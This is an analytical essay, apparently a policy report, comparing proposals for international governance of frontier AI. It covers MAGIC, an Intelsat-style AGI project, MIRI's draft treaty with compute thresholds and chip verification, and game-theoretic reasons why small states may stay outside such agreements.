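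MAGIC would hold the model weights. Its first products would be scientific discoveries such as new medicines, which every member could use because knowledge costs almost nothing to copy. If MAGIC later built safe general-purpose systems, members would also share the profits.

Hausenloy and colleagues give neither a voting rule nor a funding formula. This is a large omission in a plan for the world's only advanced AI developer, because somebody would have to decide when a system was safe enough to release, and to whom. Hausenloy and colleagues also expect security to limit who can work there, so many countries would observe the ban but few would take part in the most advanced research. A small state would give up the right to build frontier AI, which it could not do anyway, in exchange for promised benefits from a laboratory where its own scientists might never work.

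Hausenloy and colleagues respond to the concern about concentrated power by saying that a few companies already make these decisions in private, and that states with no influence today would gain some. This is a fair criticism of the present situation, but companies compete with one another and governments can regulate them, whereas MAGIC would have no competitor and no regulator. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that several research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one, and mention a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative. A leak could also do unusual harm. If researchers found a way to get the same abilities from a smaller model, someone who obtained the method could use it to make the largest models much more powerful.

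MAGIC depends even more on the leading states than an inspectorate does. Its advocates imagine it growing out of national bans in the United States and a few other countries that together oversee most advanced development, but they do not discuss how likely those bans are. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, has drafted an agreement that would halt development without creating a joint laboratory.

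### Shares in a joint project

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites and had exact rules for who made its decisions. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed temporary agreements to own the system together. Members invested money and paid for the satellite time they used. They received a return on their investment and free access to Intelsat's inventions.

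Votes depended on expected use, which the founders estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance calls within the United States, such as those to Hawaii, which increased the American share. Forethought puts that share at 60.1 percent initially. New members could take up to 17 percent of the votes, reducing each founder's share proportionally. Forethought gives 50.5 percent as the lowest possible American share, but 83 percent of 60.1 is 49.9, so the initial share was probably nearer 61 percent.

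The United States had a majority of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 percent between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement, so Europe could delay them but not block them permanently. In practice, most votes were unanimous.

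Permanent agreements replaced the temporary ones in 1973. They limited the American share to 40 percent, regardless of how much the United States used the system, and added an assembly in which each country had one vote. A board with weighted votes still handled daily business. Over several years, management also passed from an American company to Intelsat itself.

The United States accepted this later loss of influence because it wanted control over the first decisions and a quick agreement. American officials kept the negotiations out of the UN, partly because they expected developing countries to ask for one vote each. The European governments negotiated as a bloc and obtained a promise that everyone would revisit the terms.

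Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026), a note labelled as unfinished work, adapted the model to AI. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. Everyone else in the project would need permission to train an AI model with more than 10²⁷ operations, a limit a thousand times higher than MAGIC's.

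Votes would be allocated by ownership. The United States would hold 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Countries and companies that joined later could buy up to 23 percent, but companies would not get votes. The remaining 10 percent would go to all countries that respected the training limit and did not attack members, with half divided equally and half by population.

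Most decisions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing the values it should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

To prevent the United States from taking over the project, Forethought proposes encrypting the weights and dividing them among the founders, so that six would have to agree to unlock them. Half the computing capacity would be outside American territory, and the leaders of every founding country could switch off any of the data centres. These safeguards address the concern about concentrated power better than anything in MAGIC, but they rely on technology that may not work. With current methods, a computer has to decrypt a model to run it. A government that seized a data centre might be able to copy the weights, or disable the switch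 before its partners noticed. Forethought says it is an open question whether anyone could enforce the agreement once one member had a decisive strategic advantage.

The need to invest would also limit which countries had influence. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project paid for one, the eight smaller founders would together owe $150 billion. Barbados would receive about 0.03 percent of the shares without paying, restricted access to the models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. It would have no seat on the board, which would admit only countries with more than 1 percent of the investment. Forethought acknowledges that the choice of founders is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to put any international check on the United States.

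This design gives Washington control of most decisions, which avoids the problem of an absent leader, at least on the American side. China could buy a share but would not be a founder. Forethought would leave Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its central role in making chips, to make Chinese membership more likely. If China refused to join, the project could intensify the race. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat, and its rival network, launched in 1971, remained small, but China is much closer to the American frontier in AI.

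The promise to renegotiate may not carry over from satellites to AGI either. In 1964 every party expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. Forethought's proposal would replace its temporary terms within five years of AGI, or in 2045 if that came sooner, but by then the American lead in AI might have grown.

### Giving more states a way to stop it

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal aimed mainly at France, Britain and the EU, calls for a central AI developer that member states could shut down. It builds on the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) that states can deter one another from seeking dominance by threatening to sabotage AI projects. The developer, a new organisation, would gather most frontier compute at a few remote sites, track chips from the factory, and build the most advanced models. States could use those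 models only for approved purposes and under monitoring.

At first the organisation would have a strong executive, like the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s, which placed several countries' coal and steel industries under one authority. Member governments would check the executive's decisions, and a parliament could dismiss it. Later, states would regain control of some computing power, possibly through quotas that account for population and need.

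The right to stop development is the most original part of the proposal. Any minority of sufficient size, perhaps 30 percent of members, could switch off computing facilities remotely, even without American or Chinese consent. A sufficiently large minority could also vote for a general pause. No other design discussed here gives smaller states so much power, although they could use it only to stop development. The last resort, a military strike on a data centre, would be open only to countries with the necessary weapons.

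This is a serious reply to the fear that a central project would have no one above it, but it would also let thirty members threaten a shutdown to win concessions on something unrelated. On the other objection, supporters argue that because so few factories make advanced chips, inspectors could track most of the chips and a hidden rival would struggle to keep up. That may be true once the United States and China have handed over their chips, but to do so, each would have to place its main advantage where other countries could switch it off. In 1946, neither superpower would accept anything comparable.

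*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) instead proposes keeping AGI inside companies. Investors around the world would buy shares in them, with better corporate governance and protection against expropriation, while governments set rules for responsible development. The paper argues that this is more practical than a new international project if AGI is close, because the companies already exist. A small state could buy shares without diplomatic approval and would receive dividends if the company did well. However, its influence would depend on how many shares it could afford, and the company's home government could still restrict what foreigners could use.

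| Design | What it does | Who pays | Who votes | Who holds the weights | How members benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-style inspectorate | Inspects large data centres | Member states, if it copies the IAEA | One vote per board member, with seats for the most advanced states | Companies | Access to chips, under Belfield's version |
| Certification | Audits national regulators | A founding group of states at first | Not settled; a mixed board | Companies | Access to markets and safe technology |
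| MAGIC | Builds all advanced AI in one laboratory | Member states, with no formula | No rule given | The laboratory | Scientific discoveries, later profits |
| Intelsat for AGI | Hires companies to build AGI | Investors, in proportion to their shares | US 52%; two-thirds rules for major decisions | Divided among nine founders | Profits and access to models, with less for non-members |
| Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy | Controls most frontier compute and develops AI | Members pool their compute | Strong executive; about 30% of members can switch off facilities | The organisation | Monitored use, later quotas |
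| Open global investment | Keeps development in companies under government rules | Shareholders | Shareholders | Companies | Dividends |

The two objections are hard to answer together. Inspection and certification concentrate little power because they leave AI spread across rival companies, but they offer the United States and China little they don't already have. Forethought's project gives the United States most of the control, which is a strong reason for it to join. Barbados or Kenya might still prefer that project to a purely American one, provided the six-founder rule held, but they would then be relying on countries such as the Netherlands and New Zealand to refuse on their behalf.

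## How would a treaty to halt superintelligence work?

MAGIC and Forethought's project would both keep building more capable AI under international control. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the research group MIRI propose that everyone stop. Their draft agreement has fifteen articles, many of which borrow from arms control treaties.

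Scher and colleagues think that developers are likely to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to make it reliably pursue the goals people intend, and that it could then kill everyone. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. They argue that a risk of that size justifies a halt that may last decades. The halt would begin well short of superintelligence, because AI that can do AI research might lead to superintelligence within months or a few years. People could keep using existing models.

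The draft defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for this ability, so the parties would treat any unauthorised training above the agreed limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

### Limits on training and research

According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), the first compute threshold to take effect was in an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023. President Trump later revoked the order. Like California's threshold, it determined which developers had extra duties. Scher and colleagues would instead ban training above a threshold a hundred times lower than California's.

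The treaty would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Developers would need approval in advance for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and would have no duties below that range. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit and had released the weights of many of them. Governments can't recall those copies, but they can try to stop people from improving them much, so a separate limit of 10²³ operations would apply to further training of finished models.

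The main limit is low even by 2025 standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier that August, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Scher and colleagues would have preferred a capability threshold, but nobody can apply one before training. They instead set the limit at a level they considered safe with the methods of the time, with a margin for better methods.

To get approval for a training run in the middle band, a developer would have to report it to the agreement's technical staff and give them supervised access to the training code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both at the site, would then each have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an official list. During the run, the staff could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if its abilities worried them. They could also grant exemptions, even above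 10²⁴ operations, for purposes such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing.

Limits on computation would achieve little if researchers kept finding ways to build more capable AI with less of it, so the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover better methods of training general-purpose models, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips and ways of making them. A research division would classify each activity as either prohibited or controlled, meaning permitted under observation. Members could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited work, and each would need penalties severe enough to deter such work. Researchers could still work on specific applications such as drug discovery, provided the work did not make AI more capable in general.

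### The register of chips

The agreement's unit of computing power is the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. Any group of connected chips more powerful than sixteen H100s would count as a covered cluster. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would exceed that threshold by accident.

Each member would have 120 days to find every covered cluster on its territory, move it into a declared facility if necessary, and submit a register of locations, quantities and serial numbers. It would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until someone certified their destruction. Sites with more than 10,000 H100s could generally stay where they are. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 could keep their chips, as other owners could, but would have to move them to a shared facility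 and use them remotely.

In an appendix on finding the chips, Scher and colleagues are less confident about the article's 120-day deadline. They expect authorities to locate clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 within ten days and those above 100 within a hundred days, but they expect the smallest covered clusters to take about two years. Most of the world's AI chips are in a few large sites, however, so a register could cover most of the computing power long before it covered most of the clusters.

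### An example from Kenya

Suppose Kenya has joined the treaty, and a university there wants to train a new language model from scratch with 5 × 10²³ operations on 100 H100s. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, one H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A hundred would perform about 10¹⁷, so the run would take about 5 × 10⁶ seconds, or 58 days.

The cluster is larger than sixteen H100s, so Kenya has to register it and the university has to move it into a monitored facility. Because the planned run falls between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the university must also submit its code and data, and the run can't start unless both the American and Chinese inspectors sign off. Kenya could complain, but only to a council made up of the American and Chinese governments.

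If the university used sixteen H100s instead of a hundred, it would not have to register the cluster, but the run would take a year and still need both signatures. If it spent the same 5 × 10²³ operations on teaching an existing model Swahili, the run would exceed the limit for further training, which is lower, and would be illegal without an exemption. An experiment with 5 × 10²¹ operations would take less than four days on sixteen chips, and the university wouldn't have to tell anyone.

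At the other extreme, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass the 10²⁴ limit in under three hours and could reach California's 10²⁶ threshold in twelve days. A register that members update every 90 days can't prevent that, so inspectors would also need to know what the chips are doing.

### How members would check on one another

The first task is to find the chips that already exist. Governments would require owners to report them and would compare the reports with manufacturers' sales records. Foreign analysts could also look for large sites, since a site with more than 10,000 H100s needs its own electrical substation and gives off heat that satellites can detect. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting aluminium smelters too, because a smelter uses about as much electricity as a large data centre and could disguise one. Smuggled chips would be harder to find. Scher and colleagues estimate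 that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

Inspectors would then follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. The small number of suppliers makes this easier. TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, two or three companies make most of the specialised memory, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, presents a diplomatic problem because China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan already lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear plants under a three-way arrangement with the United States, even though Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

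Checking what chips are doing is the hardest technical step. Training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so connecting them with slow cables would make large training runs impractical while still letting people use existing models. Inspectors could also install cameras, measure electricity use, and repeat some of the declared work to see whether the results match. If they still couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Chips that securely report their own activity would make much of this unnecessary, but Scher and colleagues think such chips are two to five years away.

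Military and intelligence sites would have more automatic monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors than other sites. This concession makes the agreement easier to sign, but a secret government project would probably be at one of these sites.

To find hidden projects, members would rely on their intelligence agencies and on people inside the projects. They would promise not to interfere with one another's satellites and other surveillance. Whistleblowers would get anonymous reporting channels, protection from retaliation, and asylum abroad for themselves and their families. If the evidence pointed to a particular building, any member could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. No country would have to accept more than twenty of these inspections a year.

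| Step | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|
| Satellite images, intercepted messages, whistleblowers abroad | Nobody's |
| Sales records and registers | States where chip companies and owners are based |
| Monitoring of factories and their equipment | Chip-making states and territories, including Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands |
| Cameras, meters and inspectors in data centres | The host state, continuously |
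| Challenge inspections | The United States and China, then the host state |

The challenge inspections in the last row have a serious weakness. Both the United States and China must agree to each one, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The other could use its intelligence services to help interpret the refusal, but Kenya would have no independent way to learn what was in the building.

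### Who would run it

Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints a director-general. The Council acts only when both countries agree. The Coalition Technical Body employs the specialists who track chips, check how owners use them and classify research. Its director-general can tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. Either country can veto the Technical Body's other proposals.

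An ordinary member would decide very little. It could request inspections, complain about another member and recommend amendments, which the Council would have to consider but could reject. It would attend a review conference every three years. It could also send a representative to the division that decides which research is prohibited. This is the closest it would have to regular influence, although the Council could overrule that division too.

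The Technical Body would have to pass everything it learned, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. Other members would not see much. They might receive a summary of test results, and the Council could invite selected members to closed discussions and show them sensitive information.

In return, a member could easily buy AI chips from other members, while sellers would normally refuse states outside the treaty. It would also have some assurance that nobody else was building superintelligence. The two Council members would pay the regular budget, so other members would not have to contribute. But a member would have to admit inspectors, police its own researchers and accept amendments it had not voted on, because an amendment would take effect for everyone once Washington and Beijing agreed. A member that objected could leave with twelve months' notice, but first it would have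 to give up or disable its covered clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment.

Scher and colleagues defend this structure on the grounds that it reflects who can build advanced AI. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, a developer elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years. Both must therefore take part, and both would insist on using their own intelligence services to check compliance. Giving an international body equivalent spying abilities would be unprecedented. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the arrangement to a defensive military alliance, in which former enemies unite against an urgent common threat.

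They also argue that a small council can respond faster when the technology changes. Speed is a good reason to let a few people lower a threshold, but the director-general already has that power. Amendments don't need to be settled in a day, so speed does not explain why other members should have no vote on them.

The Council could admit more states. Scher and colleagues expect that countries with significant power or specific leverage over AI development might join, but they leave the choice to negotiators. In May 2026, MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement described the Council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China.

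### How the halt would end

The agreement itself has no end date and lists no conditions for lifting the limits. Scher and colleagues suggest some in their explanation of it:

- Alignment researchers should have a record, over several years, of solving the problems they set out to solve.
- Experts should agree that the methods would work on superintelligence.
- Governments should have strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
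- Any further development should take place in a cautious project under global monitoring.

World leaders might add conditions for ending the halt, such as ones about unemployment or the concentration of power. Since the Council would decide by consensus, either superpower could keep the halt in place. If both wanted to end it early, no other member could stop them, even if the conditions were unmet.

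The halt could also end if a superpower withdrew. The withdrawal rules would require the United States, for instance, to disable its data centres or hand them over before leaving, but it is hard to see who would enforce this. Scher and colleagues mention North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. They suggest several possible remedies but do not include them in the draft. The two superpowers could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, or put important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy the chips if either superpower left.

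### Two other drafts

Andrea Miotti, one of the researchers behind MAGIC, had drafted a shorter treaty two years earlier. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) also sets the limit at 10²⁴ operations. Each state would itself regulate developers between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ operations and report its own large concentrations of chips. States would later negotiate the creation of an agency to verify this. The treaty would need only two ratifications, and would take effect 60 days after the second.

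Miotti's ban covers training, possessing and using models above the limit. It would have outlawed GPT-4, which was already on sale. The later draft restricts users much less but has much stricter verification.

The other draft, MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its rules on training and chips are almost the same as those in the November agreement, but it distributes power very differently. All members would meet at least once a year, with one vote each, to set policy, adopt the budget and elect ten of the fifteen members of an executive council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold the other seats, without a veto.

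| | Miotti's treaty | The book's draft | The November agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training ban | Above 10²⁴ operations | Above 10²⁴ | Above 10²⁴ |
| Lower threshold | 10²¹; each state regulates | 10²²; an international agency approves | 10²²; American and Chinese inspectors approve |
| Existing models above the limit | Banned | Usable | Usable |
| Main decisions | An agency, not yet designed | All members, and a council of fifteen | The United States and China |
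| Challenge inspections | Left to later negotiations | Eight of fifteen council members | The United States and China together |
| Amendments | Members discuss changes every year | Any member can block them | The United States and China together |
| Budget | Not stated | All members, on a scale like the UN's | Council members |
| Condition for ending the ban | Compelling evidence that the agency can build superintelligence safely | None in the text | Suggested, but not in the articles |

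Under the book's draft, eight elected countries could send inspectors to a site in China or the United States over the objections of all five permanent members. Barbados could be one of the eight, and even without a council seat it could block an amendment. The draft is much closer to what Baruch wanted in 1946, and it would probably face the same opposition. The November agreement gives smaller countries almost none of this influence, to make it easier for the superpowers to join.

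### Would the limits hold?

Every draft treaty assumes that dangerous AI needs a great deal of computation. But *The Limits of Thresholds*, by the Canadian AI company Cohere, argues that compute measures neither what a model can do nor how much risk it poses. Scher and colleagues accept that compute is only a proxy, but they worry more that it becomes a worse one over time, because the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year.

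Sixteen H100s, which nobody has to register, would need two years to train a model using 10²⁴ operations. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate, after five years the same chips could train an equally capable model in three days. The Technical Body could lower its thresholds to compensate, but clusters of fewer than 100 chips are already difficult to find. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

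Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, roughly as much as two years of ordinary progress. An entirely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips from the start.

Scher and colleagues reply that these dangers are the reason for restricting research. Their reply is consistent, but it makes the whole agreement depend on the research restrictions, which are the hardest part to verify. Developing a new algorithm may take only a few people and ordinary computers, without the power line that a data centre needs.

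They still think a research ban could work well enough. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview them, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. After the Cold War, an international centre paid Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful research, and something similar might keep AI researchers from selling their skills. Most researchers also want to obey the law, publish and earn a salary, so ending publication and funding in the field would slow it considerably.

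That is plausible for the large, open research community that produces most advances today, but much less so for a small government team. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with common hardware might escape notice. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and tens of millions have some technical knowledge of AI. If a secret team did make a breakthrough, the limits on chips would still restrict how far it could develop the idea, at least for a while.

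Monitoring scientists and centralising data centres could also help a government control its own citizens. Scher and colleagues concede this, but argue that without a halt, one to ten people could control superintelligence, and that this would be far worse for freedom. They propose narrow legal powers and international oversight as safeguards.

Another gap is that the draft lets people run existing models freely, because in August 2025 none seemed able to contribute much to building superintelligence. Models have improved a great deal since then. If some of them can now do a substantial part of AI research, a government could obey every limit on training and still use them to look for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues warned that waiting would cause this problem, and that checking how people use existing models would require more intrusive controls and might be impossible.

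### What people would lose

The agreement would deprive people of benefits that more capable AI might have brought, including treatments for diseases, and would hurt companies and investors. Scher and colleagues reply that people would keep the models they already have, and that the exemptions would allow specialised systems for medicine and science. Existing models and specialised systems would make up for only part of the loss, and nobody knows in advance which discoveries would have needed a more capable general model.

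The lost benefits might include progress on safety. Several companies hope to use advanced AI to do alignment research. If that works, a short pause might be enough, and a ban on better models would remove the most useful research assistants. Scher and colleagues call this plan an irresponsible gamble, arguing that AI may become too dangerous to use before it is capable enough to solve the problem. They offer arguments for this rather than experiments, and whether they are right probably depends on how gradually AI's abilities and dangers increase together.

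Much of the disagreement is about the size of the risk and how long alignment will take. Someone who expects a one in ten chance of extinction and decades of difficult research will think a halt is worth its drawbacks, but someone who expects a solution within a few years will not. Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the danger substantially. They designed the agreement to last much longer because a short halt might expire before the research was finished, and governments could end a long one early once they were confident.

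## Why is broad participation hard?

Even if every government agreed that superintelligence was dangerous, they would still have to settle how to share the burden of preventing it. A safer world would benefit a country whether or not it had signed a treaty, admitted inspectors or given up a profitable industry. Economists call such a benefit a public good, and they call a state that enjoys it without contributing a free-rider.

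### The incentive to stay outside

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) models treaties that no higher authority can enforce. In the simplest version, each of N identical states can contribute at a cost c to itself, and each contribution gives every state, including the contributor, a benefit b. Since b is smaller than c, no state gains by contributing alone. But N times b is larger than c, so all of them would gain if everyone contributed. States first choose whether to join the treaty. The members then decide together whether to contribute, while outsiders decide individually and therefore don't.

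With k members, each member receives kb and contributes c, so contributing is worthwhile for them only if k is at least c/b. The stable number of members is the smallest whole number that meets this condition.

Suppose there are 20 states, and each one that joins a treaty provides a benefit (b) of 1 to every state, including itself, and gives up 3.5 (c). If four join, each member receives 4 and gives up 3.5, a net gain of 0.5, while each of the 16 outsiders receives 4 and gives up nothing. No member wants to leave, because the other three would each lose 0.5 by continuing, so they would stop and the one that left would get nothing. No outsider wants to join, because a fifth member would gain only 1.5, less than the 4 it already receives. The treaty of four therefore produces a total gain of 66, whereas if all 20 joined, each would gain 16.5, for a total of 330.

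If all twenty joined, they could not credibly threaten to stop paying if anyone left. After one departure, the other nineteen would still gain 15.5 each by continuing to pay and would gain nothing by stopping.

| Benefit b | Cost c | Members | Gain per member | Gain per outsider | Gain each if all 20 pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 16.5 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 36.5 |
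| 1 | 19.5 | 20 | 0.5 | no outsiders | 0.5 |

In Barrett's model, doubling the benefit of cooperation halves the membership, and every state joins only when there is almost nothing to gain. Barrett assumes that members always keep their promises, so the shortfall comes entirely from states that never sign, and better inspections would not reduce it.

Real states differ in size. In the climate model of *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (2022), a country gains by joining an agreement only if the other members' combined population is no more than twice its own. Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, would stay out of any agreement whose other members had more than 600,000 people in total. A small country that joins has to cut its emissions per person sharply, while the other members increase their own cuts only slightly because there are so few extra people to benefit.

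That rule does not carry over neatly to AI. Barbados has no frontier industry, so a promise of restraint would require almost no sacrifice and achieve almost nothing. Similarly, *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) cites a finding that large climate-treaty coalitions whose members have different costs and benefits can be stable only if they include countries that contribute little. The Norwegian-Finnish appeal fits this pattern so far. By 20 November, 32 states supported it, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), but none of the countries that launched it hosts a frontier developer.

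### Why superintelligence may be different

In Barrett's model each contribution helps a little, as it does with climate change. In later work, summarised by Anomaly (2009) in *Book Review*, Barrett distinguishes problems by how many countries have to act. One capable country could deflect an asteroid for everyone. Slowing climate change takes many countries but not all of them, since Monaco's emissions hardly matter. Polio disappears only if every country eliminates it, so the least successful country determines the result, which economists call a weakest-link problem.

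If superintelligence would be as dangerous as the MIRI Technical Governance Team believes, one careless project outside the treaty could cause the disaster its members had held back to prevent. Every state able to build superintelligence, or to host someone else who does, would therefore have to hold back. Eradicating polio similarly requires every country to stop the virus, whereas cutting emissions limits climate change even if some countries don't take part.

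Suppose five states could build superintelligence, and every state receives a benefit B only if all five refrain. Each of the five gives up something worth c by refraining. None of them can free-ride, because a state that builds superintelligence loses B too. As long as B is larger than c, each will refrain if it trusts the others to.

The difficulty is then trust. If each of five capable states thinks every other has an independent 90 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all four others do so is 0.9⁴, or 66 percent, so holding back is worthwhile only if B is at least 1.5 times c. With ten capable states, B would have to be at least 2.6 times c. Each new state that becomes capable of building superintelligence makes holding back less attractive to the others. Inspection would help by giving states a reason to trust one another.

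But the argument only works for governments that expect superintelligence to be a shared disaster. A government that thinks it could control the technology may expect a decisive strategic advantage from building it, and would see refraining as giving up that advantage. A government certain that superintelligence would kill its own citizens would refrain even without a treaty. Barrett similarly argues that banning the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer was so clearly worthwhile that every industrial country would have wanted to do it even if no others did. Governments' views on AI probably fall between these two extremes, and differ from one another.

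### When a small state starts to matter

Most states have no part in this chain. The 24 poorest economies have less than 0.1% of the world's data-centre capacity, according to Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026). A treaty can succeed without the signature of a state that can neither build superintelligence nor host the computers for it.

A state whose participation isn't needed has a weaker bargaining position. It has as much to lose as anyone, but it can't threaten to spoil the agreement, so nobody has a selfish reason to pay it to join. By contrast, rich countries had a selfish reason to help poor ones eliminate smallpox, because the virus could return from any country where it survived. Even then, international donors provided only $98 million, while the countries with the disease spent $200 million, according to Global Policy's *Smallpox and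 Global Governance*. The United States, the largest donor, now recovers its contribution every 26 days in savings on vaccination and health care. If rich governments were that reluctant when the return was so good, a state whose participation they don't need should not expect much. It can still argue that it deserves a say because it shares the danger, but that argument relies on other states caring about fairness.

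A small state has more bargaining power if it can become a haven for companies that want to avoid a treaty. It needs no AI researchers of its own to offer a foreign company land, electricity and freedom from the treaty's rules. Governments already compete for data centres. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) mentions Uzbekistan's tax exemptions and cheap electricity, and India's tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud and data-centre companies. The host's position also becomes stronger once a company has built a data centre there, because the company can't move the building. The treaty's members might then offer a great deal to get that state to join.

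An outsider could quickly become a threat to a treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes the representative threat as an outsider that was far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the legal limit, and starts building a data centre to house them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Finke therefore recommends letting members withdraw on four months' notice, so that they could respond in time. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice, by which point such an outsider could have been training models for eight months.

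A country with no data centres could still matter if smugglers send chips through its port, or if it lets local companies buy them for resale. The MIRI Technical Governance Team worries that a few leading researchers could greatly strengthen a project outside the treaty by joining it, and that members might secretly move forbidden work abroad. If the computation needed for a given model keeps falling threefold a year, more countries will be able to host its development.

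The power to spoil an agreement can be dangerous for a small state, because it gives others a reason to threaten the state as well as a reason to pay it. MIRI's draft agreement would allow measures that escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks and the seizure of hardware, including against states that never signed.

### What joining costs

A treaty's members have to watch the states outside it, so monitoring is most expensive at first, when there are many outsiders and few members to share the work. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects small countries to hesitate most, because the cost is large relative to their economies and they have less intelligence capacity to build on. It proposes that large economies, including the United States and China, do most of the early monitoring and help pay for poorer members. This is sensible, but it gives small states a reason to wait, since joining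 becomes cheaper every year.

Even with help paying the shared costs, a member of MIRI's treaty would still have to find computing clusters, control research and prosecute people who broke the rules at home. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, warned at a panel in New Delhi in February that standards have no effect unless an agency can enforce them, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026). Public health offers a precedent. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) notes that countries' ability to carry out the International Health Regulations, which require them to prepare for outbreaks, has lagged behind their formal promises.

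Many governments also lack specialists who could judge what a treaty would require of them. According to Global Issues, the UN technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that high-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams, while low-income countries have six, so most low-income countries have none. Gill added that many countries can't test AI models that others have developed. A government that can't run such tests has to rely on a foreign country's assessment of the danger when deciding whether to accept restrictions.

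Smaller states also have few diplomats. The Paris Call and the Bridgetown summit were only two weeks apart. The World Bank advises developing countries to take part in global dialogues, develop common policies with their neighbours, join existing treaties, cooperate on enforcement across borders and help write technical standards. Each suggestion is reasonable, but two officials could not follow them all and also run AI policy at home.

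The main international committee on AI standards helps define terms such as "safety" and "risk", and companies use its standards to show that their products are trustworthy. Only a third of the committee's members are from developing countries, although most of the world's countries are developing.

Some absences may reflect a lack of interest. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the UN's work as an extra layer alongside groups with more restricted membership, and says many UN members are indifferent. Outsiders can't easily distinguish a government that doesn't care from one that has nobody to send. But indifference is becoming less common. At the General Assembly in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017.

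### Dependence on foreign suppliers

A government may want to join an agreement and still worry about how its AI suppliers, or their home governments, would react. The World Bank examined the signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains. These countries, which include Norway, Singapore, the Philippines and the United Kingdom, tend to rely on the United States for defence and trade, while the United States depends on them much less as export markets. This does not show that Washington forced anyone to sign, and the World Bank mentions investment opportunities as another possible reason. But any of these governments would have to think carefully before joining a treaty that restricted American companies against Washington's wishes.

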